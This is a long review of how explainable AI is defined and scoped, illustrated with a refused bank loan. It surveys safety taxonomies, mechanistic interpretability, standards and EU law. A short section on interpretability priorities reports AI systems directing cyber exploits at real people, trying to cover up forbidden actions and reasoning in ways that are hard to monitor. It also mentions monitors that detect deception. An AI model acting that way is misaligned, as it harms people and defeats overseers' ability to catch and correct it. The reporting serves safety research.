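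Research on people working with robots, tutoring programs and other software agents also falls partly outside the definition. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) observes that AI researchers tend to write "explainable" and machine-learning researchers "interpretable". It mentions explainable planning as work that considers a whole system without any learning algorithm. It also asks whether an agent should explain itself before, during or after a task, which matters to someone working beside a robot.

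But their formal definition has no place for the planners:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

R is the set of training records, F the features in each record, and T the outcomes to predict. L is the learning algorithm, I is a function that represents L's logic in a form people can understand, and E is the resulting explanation. For the bank, R would be its past loans, F would include income and debts, and T would be whether each borrower repaid. A planner that works from a hand-written description of its actions has no training records or outcomes to learn from. Rosenfeld and Richardson say they are concerned with agents that use machine learning, so the formula suits their purpose. Anyone who used it as a general definition of explainability would unintentionally exclude such planners.

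Some authors use "explainable AI" for the wider field and then divide it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) distinguishes data-driven XAI, which explains the inner mechanisms of algorithms, from goal-driven XAI, in which robots and similar systems explain their actions to lay users. It explicitly excludes goal-driven XAI as irrelevant to its subject, so readers know what it doesn't cover.

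Zhong has tried to bring the methods together in one formal framework. It divides any explanation into up to five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, carrying out an optional post-hoc analysis, and combining the results into an account for a particular person. For the refused loan, an analyst would record that the attribution scores came from the finished network, that they depended on an assumption about the typical applicant, and how the bank's letter used them. Zhong applies the framework to attribution, surrogates and counterfactuals, as well as to rule-based models and argumentation, but not to planning. The framework helps people describe different methods in the same terms, but it doesn't help them decide which explanation is better. As Zhong says, fitting a method into it does not establish that the explanation is faithful or that anyone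 understood it.

### The case for a narrow scope and the case against

The best reason to limit XAI to trained models is that researchers can then compare explanation methods directly. They can run two attribution methods on the same network and the same applicants, remove the inputs that each method ranks highest, and see which removal changes the network's estimate more. It is hard to imagine a similar test for comparing an attribution chart with a planner's answer to "why not go the other way?".

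Trained models also pose a special problem because nobody chose the rules they follow. Molnar's introduction mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a rule that a programmer would have known about if they had written it themselves.

However, the shared tests are less settled than this argument implies. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that researchers test the faithfulness of heatmaps by randomising the model, altering its inputs or retraining it. These tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. They also consider the hope that XAI theory will catch up with its methods, as may be happening in deep learning. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their models' predictions improving, whereas XAI has no comparable signal of progress. If they are right, the narrow scope has not yet brought its main benefit.

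Restricting XAI to machine learning is also rather arbitrary. Imagine two banks with identical scoring rules, one fitted by a program to past loans and the other written by a loan officer. Both banks refuse the same applicants and can give them the same reasons, but only explaining the fitted rule would count as XAI. Some of the field's methods also work on rules that weren't learned from data. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise research on counterfactual explanations for having a precise objective, such as finding the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. A bank could pursue that objective just as well with the loan officer's rule.

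Some reviews, such as a comparison of attribution methods, can therefore reasonably cover only trained models, but "explanation of trained models" is a poor definition of XAI. Reviewers who cover only these models can call their subject "explainable machine learning", as *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) does in its title, so that readers are less likely to assume that the findings apply to planners.

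### The eight test works

Under the broad version in the table, a work counts as XAI if it explains a trained model, builds a model that people can follow, or tests explanations of a model. The post-hoc version follows Moshkovitz and colleagues' definition and also includes studies that test such explanations.

| Work | Broad | Post-hoc | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature attribution for a classifier | In | In | It explains the output of a trained model. |
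| 2. Short scoring rule | In | Out | A program fitted the rule to past records, but the rule is interpretable by design. |
| 3. MYCIN | Out | Out | Its builders gathered the rules from specialists. |
| 4. Planner that explains its plan | Out | Out | The planner searches for actions and need not learn anything. |
| 5. Circuit analysis of a language model | In | In | It analyses a finished model's internal computations. |
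| 6. User study of a recommender | Unclear | Unclear | The system predicts from other users' ratings, which may or may not count as a trained model. |
| 7. Legal analysis of a right to explanation | Out | Out | It studies the law and explains no model. |
| 8. Language model that gives its own reasons | In | In | Moshkovitz and colleagues list written-out reasoning among post-hoc techniques. |

Whether the last work counts as XAI depends more on that list than on the word "post-hoc", because the language models wrote their reasoning before they answered and no separate method produced it. The circuit analysis counts for a similar reason, because Moshkovitz and colleagues, unlike Afroogh and colleagues, include mechanistic interpretability in XAI.

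## Deciding whether explainable AI is part of safe AI

Some authors define explainable AI (XAI) by its purpose and place it within safe AI, which aims to prevent harm. They don't need to limit XAI to machine learning, because a rule written by a loan officer can harm an applicant as easily as one fitted to past records. But they may have to leave out explanations that don't prevent harm. Authors often place XAI within safe AI without defining it, by listing it as a topic in a survey of safety research. A reviewer then has to work out what the author counts as XAI from the survey's headings and searches.

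### A branch of assurance

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications to see how safety research was developing. They divided the field into technical safety, ethics and policy, then used a scheme from DeepMind's safety researchers to divide technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining what a system is for, which at the bank would include deciding what the network should predict. Robustness means designing the system to withstand disturbances, which would include keeping the network's estimates sensible in a recession. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system while it operates, which would include being able to stop the network and find out why it refuses people.

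Juric and colleagues put explainability and interpretability under assurance, along with privacy and interruptibility (whether people can safely interrupt a system). Their search query for explainability was:

("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR "AI") AND "explainable"

A separate query searched for "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence". They adjusted their queries in Scopus until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant, then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. The searches covered work from 1985 to 2019. They found that interpretability, including XAI, contributed more than any other topic to the growth of safety research.

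### Fuzzy rules and forecasts

Neither of these two queries contains a word about safety or harm, so a paper on forecasting sales with explainable machine learning would count as safety research whatever its purpose. Some of the other queries are more restrictive. The one for interruptibility required the word "risk", and the one for value alignment (giving AI systems goals that match human values) required "ethics".

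The 90% figure doesn't rule this out, because Juric and colleagues don't define relevance. If they counted any paper about explainability as relevant, the sales paper would qualify. The figure also doesn't show how many papers the queries missed.

Nearly all the queries searched every field of a record, which in Scopus includes the list of references. A paper on interpretable fuzzy rules could match just by citing an article from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. (Fuzzy rules use graded terms, so that an applicant's debts can be "high" to some degree.)

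The results are about what one would expect from such a search. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), followed by *IEEE Access* (237). Common keywords included "forecasting" (1,289 papers), "decision trees" (1,017) and "fuzzy systems" (929). These counts pool all the technical topics, so they don't show which query produced a keyword. But "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems" most likely came from the queries for explainability and interpretability, since people have long valued both methods for being readable. Most of the other technical queries used terms such as "adversarial examples" and "reward hacking".

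Juric and colleagues suggest that fuzzy and knowledge-based systems are emerging as complements to deep learning. A simpler explanation is that the queries returned an older literature on readable models, much of it written by people who weren't thinking about AI safety.

The growth in AI safety research reported in this study depends largely on whether XAI counts as safety research. If, for example, papers on explainability rose from 100 to 1,000 a year while papers on all other safety topics rose from 100 to 200, safety research would grow sixfold with XAI included (from 200 to 1,200) but only double without it. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their queries may over- or underestimate the literature and that they did not read every paper. They also note that much safety research appears only as preprints or on blogs, and that some organisations withhold theirs, so the databases probably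 understate other safety topics.

### Where other safety surveys put explanation

Alignment research, a large part of AI safety, tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) list interpretability as one of four objectives, with robustness, controllability and ethicality. They also treat it as a kind of assurance, meaning a way to gather evidence about whether a system is aligned. They want this evidence because a dishonest system might behave well whenever people test it. Testers who could follow its internal reasoning would not have to rely on its behaviour alone. Ji and colleagues describe all four objectives as means to alignment, not ends in themselves, so on their view an explanation is valuable for what it helps people achieve.

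They also divide interpretability research in several ways, and credit one division to ARCHES (2020), Critch and Krueger's research agenda on AI and human existential safety. This division separates explainability research, which aims to find out why a model gives a particular output, from transparency research, which aims to understand the model's internals. Attribution scores for the refused applicant would belong to explainability, and an account of what each unit in the network does would belong to transparency.

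The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "explainability" more narrowly. It sets out the result of an April 2025 meeting on priorities for safety research, attended by more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It puts interpretability under verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Within interpretability, it lists explainability separately from mechanistic interpretability and uses the term only for methods that attribute a model's behaviour to features of its inputs. It has further entries for the faithfulness of language models' written reasoning and for tracing behaviour back to training data, both of which many authors would call XAI.

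| Taxonomy | Place of explanation | What "explainability" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Assurance, within technical safety | Whatever a search for "explainable" finds, grouped with interpretability |
| ARCHES, as cited by Ji and colleagues | Research on existential safety | Why a model gives an output, but not how it works inside |
| Ji and colleagues | An objective of alignment and a kind of assurance | One part of interpretability |
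| Song and colleagues | Interpretability, within verification | Attribution of behaviour to inputs |

Surveys also define "assurance" differently. Song and colleagues use it to mean the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, including its specification and design, which Juric and colleagues treat as separate. So two surveys can both place XAI under assurance and still disagree about what XAI is for.

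Song and colleagues also focus on general-purpose AI, such as chat systems, and exclude policy research. A study of attribution scores for a bank's credit network would use a method on their list, but the network would mostly be outside their scope. A reviewer who took their list as a definition of XAI would therefore miss much of the work on lending, and might not notice because the method would still be on the list.

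### Mechanistic interpretability, inside XAI and outside

The separate entry for mechanistic interpretability reflects its history. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that the researcher Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. Circuits are groups of connected components that perform a task. Saliency methods, which produce heatmaps of images, dominated interpretability research on images in 2020 but were meeting growing scepticism. Olah was therefore separating his work from the kind of feature attribution that many authors regard as typical XAI.

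A separate community also formed around the term. Many of its members came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and worried that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums. Academic researchers in language processing had been studying similar questions with similar methods for years, and some complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their results.

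Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in current use. Suppose an analyst notices that one unit in the bank's network is active whenever an applicant has missed payments. This finding is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because the analyst looked inside the model, but not in the narrow technical sense, because nobody has shown that the unit affects the estimate of risk.

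The analyst could test this with activation patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes as three runs. The analyst first runs the application of the neighbour who had missed no payments and stores the value of every unit. Suppose the network estimates the neighbour's risk at 18%. The analyst then runs the refused applicant's details, which give 31%, and runs them again with that one unit's value replaced by the neighbour's. If the estimate falls to 21%, the replacement has removed 10 of the 13 percentage points between the two women's estimates. This is good evidence that the unit helps to carry information about missed payments to the output. Some researchers require more than this and reserve the term for a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work.

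The other two meanings are cultural. One covers any research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, so whether the analyst's finding counted would depend on who made it. The other covers all research on interpreting AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that academics have increasingly embraced the label as it has attracted students and grants.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka place mechanistic interpretability within XAI. By the usual classification, they reason, it is post-hoc, because researchers apply it to trained networks, and model-specific, because it depends on how a network is built. Their definition of XAI, all efforts to uncover the reasoning and behaviour of AI systems, is broad enough to include it. But their table of terms limits explainable AI to post-hoc explanations of decisions. The table describes interpretable AI as models that are transparent by design, and gives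 its goal as "understanding of models' functioning". Mechanistic interpretability shares that goal, but it is post-hoc, like explainable AI.

A sharp division based on methods would be hard to defend. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers have readopted gradient-based attribution, which measures how the output would respond to small changes in the input, even though the term "mechanistic interpretability" was coined to exclude it. The division between communities is more real, and it affects what a reviewer will find. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications from 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". The true difference in the amount of research is surely smaller, because the database doesn't list blogs and forums, and some people study a network's components without using the term. Still, reviewers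 who count mechanistic interpretability as part of XAI will find hardly any of it if they search only for "explainable artificial intelligence".

### New priorities at Anthropic

The aims of this research are also changing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has turned towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

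One reason is that people may be less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such actions, and they may not be able to learn this from a record of the outputs. The team therefore works on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

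A year earlier, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular problems in making advanced AI go well (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

These changes make the research easier to classify as safe AI but harder to classify as mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Suppose a monitor detects from a model's internal activity that the model is probably deceiving a user, but does not reveal the steps that led to the deception. It would help make AI safe, but it would not translate the network's computations into an algorithm. A reviewer who used "mechanistic interpretability" to mean all safety research on models' internals would miss this kind of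 work.

### Does a loan explanation prevent harm?

The taxonomies show where authors have put XAI, but they don't provide a test for whether it belongs there. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simple test that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this criterion against two narrower views of the field. Some people reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause, which would exclude anything to do with an ordinary loan. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, with methods such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. A bank's engineers might use explanations in that way, but a letter to an applicant would hardly qualify. Their criterion has neither restriction. It covers bias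 and economic harm as well as catastrophes, so a wrongful refusal counts as a harm. It is less obvious that explaining a refusal is a way of preventing that harm.

There is a good case that explainable AI is not part of safe AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss algorithmic recourse, which tells people who received an unfavourable decision what would have changed it. Such an explanation can help people understand the decision, and possibly challenge it, even if it is not detailed enough for anyone to improve the model. It therefore need not aim to reduce future harm. They add that transparency may be valuable in itself when a system makes important decisions about people. For example, if a bank has sound reasons to refuse a loan to an applicant who missed two payments, telling her why prevents no harm, but she may still be owed an explanation.

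Now suppose that both missed payments belonged to another customer with the same name. If the bank uses the short scoring rule and tells her how she got her five points, she can spot the mistake and have it corrected. Her score drops to three and she gets the loan. The explanation has reduced a harm to her without changing the rule. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give little weight to this possibility when they contrast recourse with work that improves a model's behaviour. But their own criterion allows for it, since people can reduce harm by correcting a decision as well as by correcting a model. They say only that recourse does not "necessarily" aim at improving models, and they accept that one piece of work can belong to several fields.

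A loan explanation can therefore qualify, depending on the project's aim. Two research teams might send applicants identical letters, but one might measure how many errors applicants find in their records and the other how satisfied they are with the bank. Only the first study clearly aims to reduce harm. A screener who applies this criterion has to look for a stated aim, and a passing remark about trustworthy AI in the introduction is weak evidence of one. A more reliable test would require a paper to name a harm and describe how the explanation is supposed to prevent it.

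The satisfaction study also shows why "XAI is part of safe AI" is too strong. The claim is true only if all XAI research is meant to prevent harm, and that study is about explanations but was not meant to prevent harm. Safe AI also includes much work that doesn't involve explanation, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The two fields overlap, and an author who says that one contains the other is either defining XAI more narrowly or, like Juric and colleagues, defining AI safety more broadly.

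### How well explanations work as safety tools

A method can aim to prevent harm without succeeding, and the surveys that include explanation in safety research also report serious doubts about the current methods. Song and colleagues write that attribution can help people diagnose a system's errors and decide who is accountable for them, but that existing tools are often unreliable. They also want mechanistic methods that find and fix flaws better than methods that treat the model as a black box, which implies that mechanistic methods do not yet do this reliably.

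Researchers probe a network by training a simple classifier to read some piece of information from its internal values. Ji and colleagues point out that even if a probe can tell from those values whether a statement is true, the network may not use that information to produce its answer. Researchers also need examples of what they are looking for before they can train a probe. Ji and colleagues see the same limit in attribution, so neither method is much help against a danger that nobody has thought of. They also note that most circuit analysis up to early 2024 concerned small models and simple tasks.

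Some explanations may describe nothing at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

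Analysts of neural networks can make the same mistake. If they check 10,000 units for a connection with deception, and each unit has a 1% chance of showing one by luck, they will find about 100 "deception units" in a network that has none. Méloux and colleagues report that attribution, probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe earlier studies in which badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random values than from trained ones.

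Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against other accounts of what the network might be computing. For a simple version of this test, the bank could run its analysis on several untrained copies of its network and accept a finding only if it was much stronger in the trained network.

Even a statistically sound method might not work against a system that misleads people. Juric and colleagues doubt the long-term value of explainability because someone or something could generate explanations that are plausible, wrong and harmful, and current approaches can't guarantee that this won't happen. They also suspect that some advanced concepts may be too difficult to explain to people without serious distortion. They therefore expect value alignment to matter more in the long run, even though XAI was driving the field's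 growth at the time.

None of this disqualifies XAI as safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's criterion, which depends on a project's aim, not its success. This helps a reviewer, because requiring success would exclude failed projects, just as requiring truth would exclude false explanations.

### The eight test works

The table applies two versions of the definition. The topic-based version follows Juric and colleagues and counts any work that explains an AI system, makes one interpretable or tests explanations, whatever its purpose. The aim-based version counts any work that concerns explanations or the understanding of AI systems and is meant to prevent or reduce harm from those systems.

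| Work | By topic | By aim | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature attribution for a classifier | In | Unclear | People can use the method to find a classifier's mistakes, or for purposes unrelated to harm. |
| 2. Short scoring rule | In | Unclear | A readable rule makes wrong predictions about prisoners easier to catch, but simplicity and accuracy can be goals in themselves. |
| 3. MYCIN | In | Unclear | Debugging can prevent bad advice, but its builders also wanted explanations for teaching and persuasion. |
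| 4. Planner that explains its plan | In | Out | The planner answers questions about its choices, with no particular harm in view. |
| 5. Circuit analysis of a language model | In | In | Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard most mechanistic interpretability as aimed at reducing harm, although this circuit only chooses a name. |
| 6. User study of a recommender | In | Out | It concerns how people respond to explanations of film recommendations. |
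| 7. Legal analysis of a right to explanation | Out | Unclear | Juric and colleagues would class it as policy. It concerns people harmed by algorithms, but a remedy may serve justice more than prevention. |
| 8. Language model that gives its own reasons | In | In | It shows that someone who trusted a model's stated reasons could miss a bias in its answers. |

Three of the four unclear verdicts concern tools with many uses. A reviewer would reach clearer verdicts on studies that apply such tools to a particular problem. For example, if doctors used feature attribution to find out why a classifier was missing tumours, their study would be included under both versions, even though the verdict on feature attribution itself is unclear under one of them.

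## Treating explainability as a requirement on every AI system

Many people who care about explainability treat it as a property that anyone can demand of a system, like security or ease of use, rather than as a field. On this view, a bank may owe a refused applicant an explanation even if its model didn't learn from data and the explanation wouldn't prevent any harm. Engineers, interface designers, standards bodies, courts and doctors all use definitions of this kind, but they demand quite different things.

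### Blanks for the engineer to fill in

Requirements engineers work out what software must do before anyone builds it. They distinguish its functions, such as estimating an applicant's risk, from non-functional requirements, which are qualities such as speed or privacy. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) treats explainability as a non-functional requirement. It defines a system as explainable with respect to a given aspect, for a given addressee in a given context, if and only if some entity, by giving information, enables that addressee to understand that aspect in that context.

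For the refused loan, S is the bank's lending system, X is its decision, and A is the applicant. C is her situation, reading the refusal letter at home with nobody to ask. E might be a program that writes the letter, and I might be the statement that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. If she then understands the refusal, the system is explainable in that respect. If A is instead an auditor and X is the network's accuracy for young applicants, the letter doesn't help, and the system may not be explainable to the auditor in that respect.

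Chazette and colleagues found nine kinds of aspects of a system that can be explained in the literature, including its decisions, its internals, its performance and what it knows about the user. They also distinguish five classes of people who may need an explanation: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. That makes 45 pairs of aspect and audience before considering context, and "the bank's system is explainable" could be true of only three of them. They conclude that explainability has several complementary definitions rather than a single one.

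A requirement for explainability needs to be especially careful about who or what can give the explanation. A loan officer could do it, but Chazette and colleagues describe explainers as systems or parts of systems. If people count as explainers, almost any system is explainable to someone whose loan officer takes enough time to explain it. Otherwise, the bank has to build or buy software that explains.

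Engineers also have to weigh requirements against one another. Chazette and colleagues list 57 qualities that explainability can affect, some for the worse. Explanations can help developers find bugs and users judge when to rely on a system, but they cost money to develop and may expose trade secrets or help people manipulate its results. If the bank published its scoring rule, for example, some applicants might move debts into a spouse's name just before applying. An engineer could therefore consider explainability for every system and still decide that a particular one needs very little.

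The requirement also extends beyond AI. Leue and colleagues applied definitions that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had written for AI to software-intensive systems in general, and *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a literature review, notes that the model being explained need not be an AI model. In one of Leue and colleagues' examples, an ambulance driver asks a traffic-management system for a safe way through a junction. The system sends a route and live pictures he can check it against. Whether or not the system uses machine learning, he needs the explanation before he reaches the junction, so Leue and colleagues list timing among their requirements, along with correctness and content suited to the recipient.

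### Source, depth and scope

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) offers a scheme for matching the explanations an application requires with those a technique can provide. The paper appeared on a preprint server only in February 2026, so a reviewer who sorts papers by posting date could mistake it for new work. The scheme has three dimensions, shown here with explanations the bank might give.

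| Dimension | Easier to supply | Harder to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the information comes from | Post-hoc rationalisation: a separate program varies the network's inputs and infers that missed payments mattered. | Introspective: the scoring rule's own points add up to five. |
| Depth: how far back the explanation goes | Attribute: missed payments and debts counted against her. | Model: missed payments carry points because past borrowers who missed them defaulted more often. |
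| Scope: what the explanation is about | Justification: why the bank refused her. | Teaching: how the model tells good risks from bad ones. |

Sheh and Monteath divide attribute explanations further. Attribute identity explanations show which facts the model used, as attribution scores do. Attribute use explanations also show how the model used them, as the scoring rule does. Sheh and Monteath argue that people disagree about whether neural networks are explainable largely because they expect different types of explanation. A bank can get attribute identity for single decisions from its network, but if it needs introspective explanations at the model depth, it will find a decision tree much easier, since rule-based models can supply all eight combinations.

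The application determines which combination to demand. If a service robot surprises someone by taking a long route round a building, Sheh and Monteath would accept a plausible, easily understood explanation, even if it isn't the true one. For legal compliance, they demand introspective explanations at the model depth. In that passage they accidentally swap two labels, calling "model" a scope and "justification" a depth, so reviewers should code from the definitions rather than the worked example.

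The scheme also leaves some common explanations hard to classify. Sheh and Monteath class "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?" as a request for teaching. But an applicant who asks how much debt she must pay off is asking about one decision, which is their criterion for justification. Two careful coders could therefore put the same counterfactual explanation in different categories.

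### Two routes to transparent AI

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, often start from what the user needs. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) treat transparency as the aim and explainable AI as one way to reach it. They regard transparent AI systems as AI-based systems that are intelligible. The table condenses the one in their paper.

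| Role | Intelligible systems | Transparent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main concept | Users can understand and predict the system | The system provides information about how it makes decisions |
| Practical approaches | – | Interpretable AI (models simple enough to read) or explainable AI (explanations of complex models' predictions) |
| Desired properties | Understandability, predictability | Interpretability, explainability |
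| Desired outcomes | Trustworthiness, reliability, safety | Accountability, fairness |

The bank could therefore become transparent either by adopting the scoring rule or by explaining its network, but only the second would involve explainable AI. This distinction avoids some of the dispute over whether interpretable models belong to XAI, because a reviewer interested in transparency can include both. But Mohseni and colleagues don't apply it consistently. In their introduction they define an XAI system as a "self-explanatory intelligent system" that describes its own reasoning, and their diagram of one includes an interpretable model. A reviewer who cites their definition should specify whether it comes from the introduction or the table.

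The outcomes in the last row link XAI to wider programmes. Mohseni and colleagues connect it to responsible AI. By their account, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey treats responsible AI as a combination of several principles, including fairness, privacy and explainability. Chazette and colleagues mention explainability as a pillar of trustworthy AI. A bank could explain every refusal clearly and still handle its customers' data badly, so a paper on responsible AI may not be about explanation.

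### What standards bodies ask for

In September 2025, international standards bodies tried to settle the vocabulary with a technical specification, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as a "property of an AI system" that lets a given human audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that explainability methods can enable interpretation as well as produce explanations, so the definition also covers the scoring rule. ISO/IEC use "explainability" as an umbrella term because, as they acknowledge, different communities discuss the same methods under the names "interpretability" or "transparency".

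A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft contains more of the vocabulary, though the wording may have changed before publication. It uses separate terms for two senses of "black box", much as Rudin distinguished secret models from incomprehensible ones. A closed box gives outsiders access only to its outputs, while an opaque box isn't interpretable in itself.

The draft's definition of an explanation matters more. Under it, an explanation expresses either a rationale or a justification in a way people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected the decision. Suppose the network refused the applicant because of her postcode, but her missed payments and debts would have been enough to refuse her under the bank's lending policy. Citing the payments and debts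 would be a justification, and so an explanation, even though the network did not rely on them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets stricter requirements in its four principles of explainable AI, published in 2021. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, and the intended recipients should be able to understand them. The explanation should also correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The letter about payments and debts would not meet this requirement. The last principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The bank's network should therefore decline to score an applicant unlike anyone in its records. Few other definitions of XAI include a similar principle, so a study of systems that recognise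 unfamiliar cases could count as XAI under NIST's principles but under hardly any other definition.

### The right to an explanation

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand an explanation in the form of "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

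The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

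Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right, which applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the right covers our applicant. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for organisations that use AI, the deployer (here the bank) must provide the explanation, not the company that supplied the system. The right also covers decisions made partly by a person, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made solely by machine.

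The starting date of Article 86 is now less certain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main obligations on listed high-risk systems. Those obligations are in the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that applicants must wait for an explanation until those rules apply.

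The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only some AI systems, even though the recitals of the amending regulation describe the Act as "horizontal rules for AI systems", meaning rules that apply across industries. Whether the right applies depends mainly on how an organisation uses a system, so a film recommender falls outside it. It also depends on what the Act counts as AI. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so a bank whose loan officer wrote its scoring rule might not owe an explanation under Article 86. It could still owe one under the GDPR if it automated the decision.

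### Does an XAI method produce what the law demands?

It arguably does. The court's suggestion about different personal data closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, which a program can generate. The bank could rerun its network without the missed payments and find that the estimate falls from 31% to 18%, below its limit of 20%. It could report this in a short, intelligible sentence that is true of the network.

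But the law also requires information that no explanation method can extract from a model. To describe the network's role in the procedure, the bank has to say whether a loan officer reviewed the case, whether that officer could overrule the network, and who set the limit at 20%. Even a perfectly accurate attribution chart of the network's estimate would leave this out, because the network doesn't contain it.

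Some XAI outputs would also fail the court's test. A printout of the network's weights would not be intelligible, and a surrogate may describe principles that the bank did not apply. An explanation that is only a justification, in the ISO/IEC draft's sense, may do the same. ISO/IEC intend their specification to help organisations comply with regulations, but a bank could meet the draft's definition of an explanation and still not meet the court's requirements.

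An XAI method is therefore best seen as providing one part of a legal explanation. The organisation must choose the relevant facts, add information the method lacks and communicate the result. A reviewer shouldn't cite a method's score on a faithfulness test as evidence that it satisfies the law, because the test covers only the method's part. There is also no agreed legal measure to use instead. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, which found the AI Act's provisions too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability.

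### Seven terms in pathology

Doctors have a different reason to define explainability, since they must decide whether to rely on a system when treating patients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven terms for AI systems that analyse tissue images. The last column below applies each term to the loan.

| Term | What it asks | At the bank |
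|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can an expert understand the reasoning from the model's structure or normal output? | An officer reads the scoring rule. |
| Explainability | Does faithful, suitable evidence accompany the output? | The estimate comes with attribution scores that the bank has checked against the network. |
| Transparency | Do outsiders have enough information to scrutinise and govern the system? | The bank publishes error rates for different groups. |
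| Causal validity | Does the highlighted feature influence the prediction? | Removing the missed payments lowers the estimate. |
| Causability | Does the explanation give an expert a useful causal understanding? | An officer recognises missed payments as a sign of financial trouble. |
| Justifiability | Can the organisation defend using the system? | The bank shows a regulator its validation results. |
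| Contestability | Can people challenge or override the output? | The applicant appeals, and an officer looks again. |

Causal validity and causability are easy to confuse, but an explanation can have one without the other. Suppose a heatmap highlights the edge of a microscope slide. If covering the edge changes the prediction, the heatmap has correctly identified something the model uses, but a pathologist learns nothing about the disease from it. A developer would find the same heatmap very useful because it reveals a fault. If a study asked only pathologists to rate explanations, they could therefore give the most useful one a low rating.

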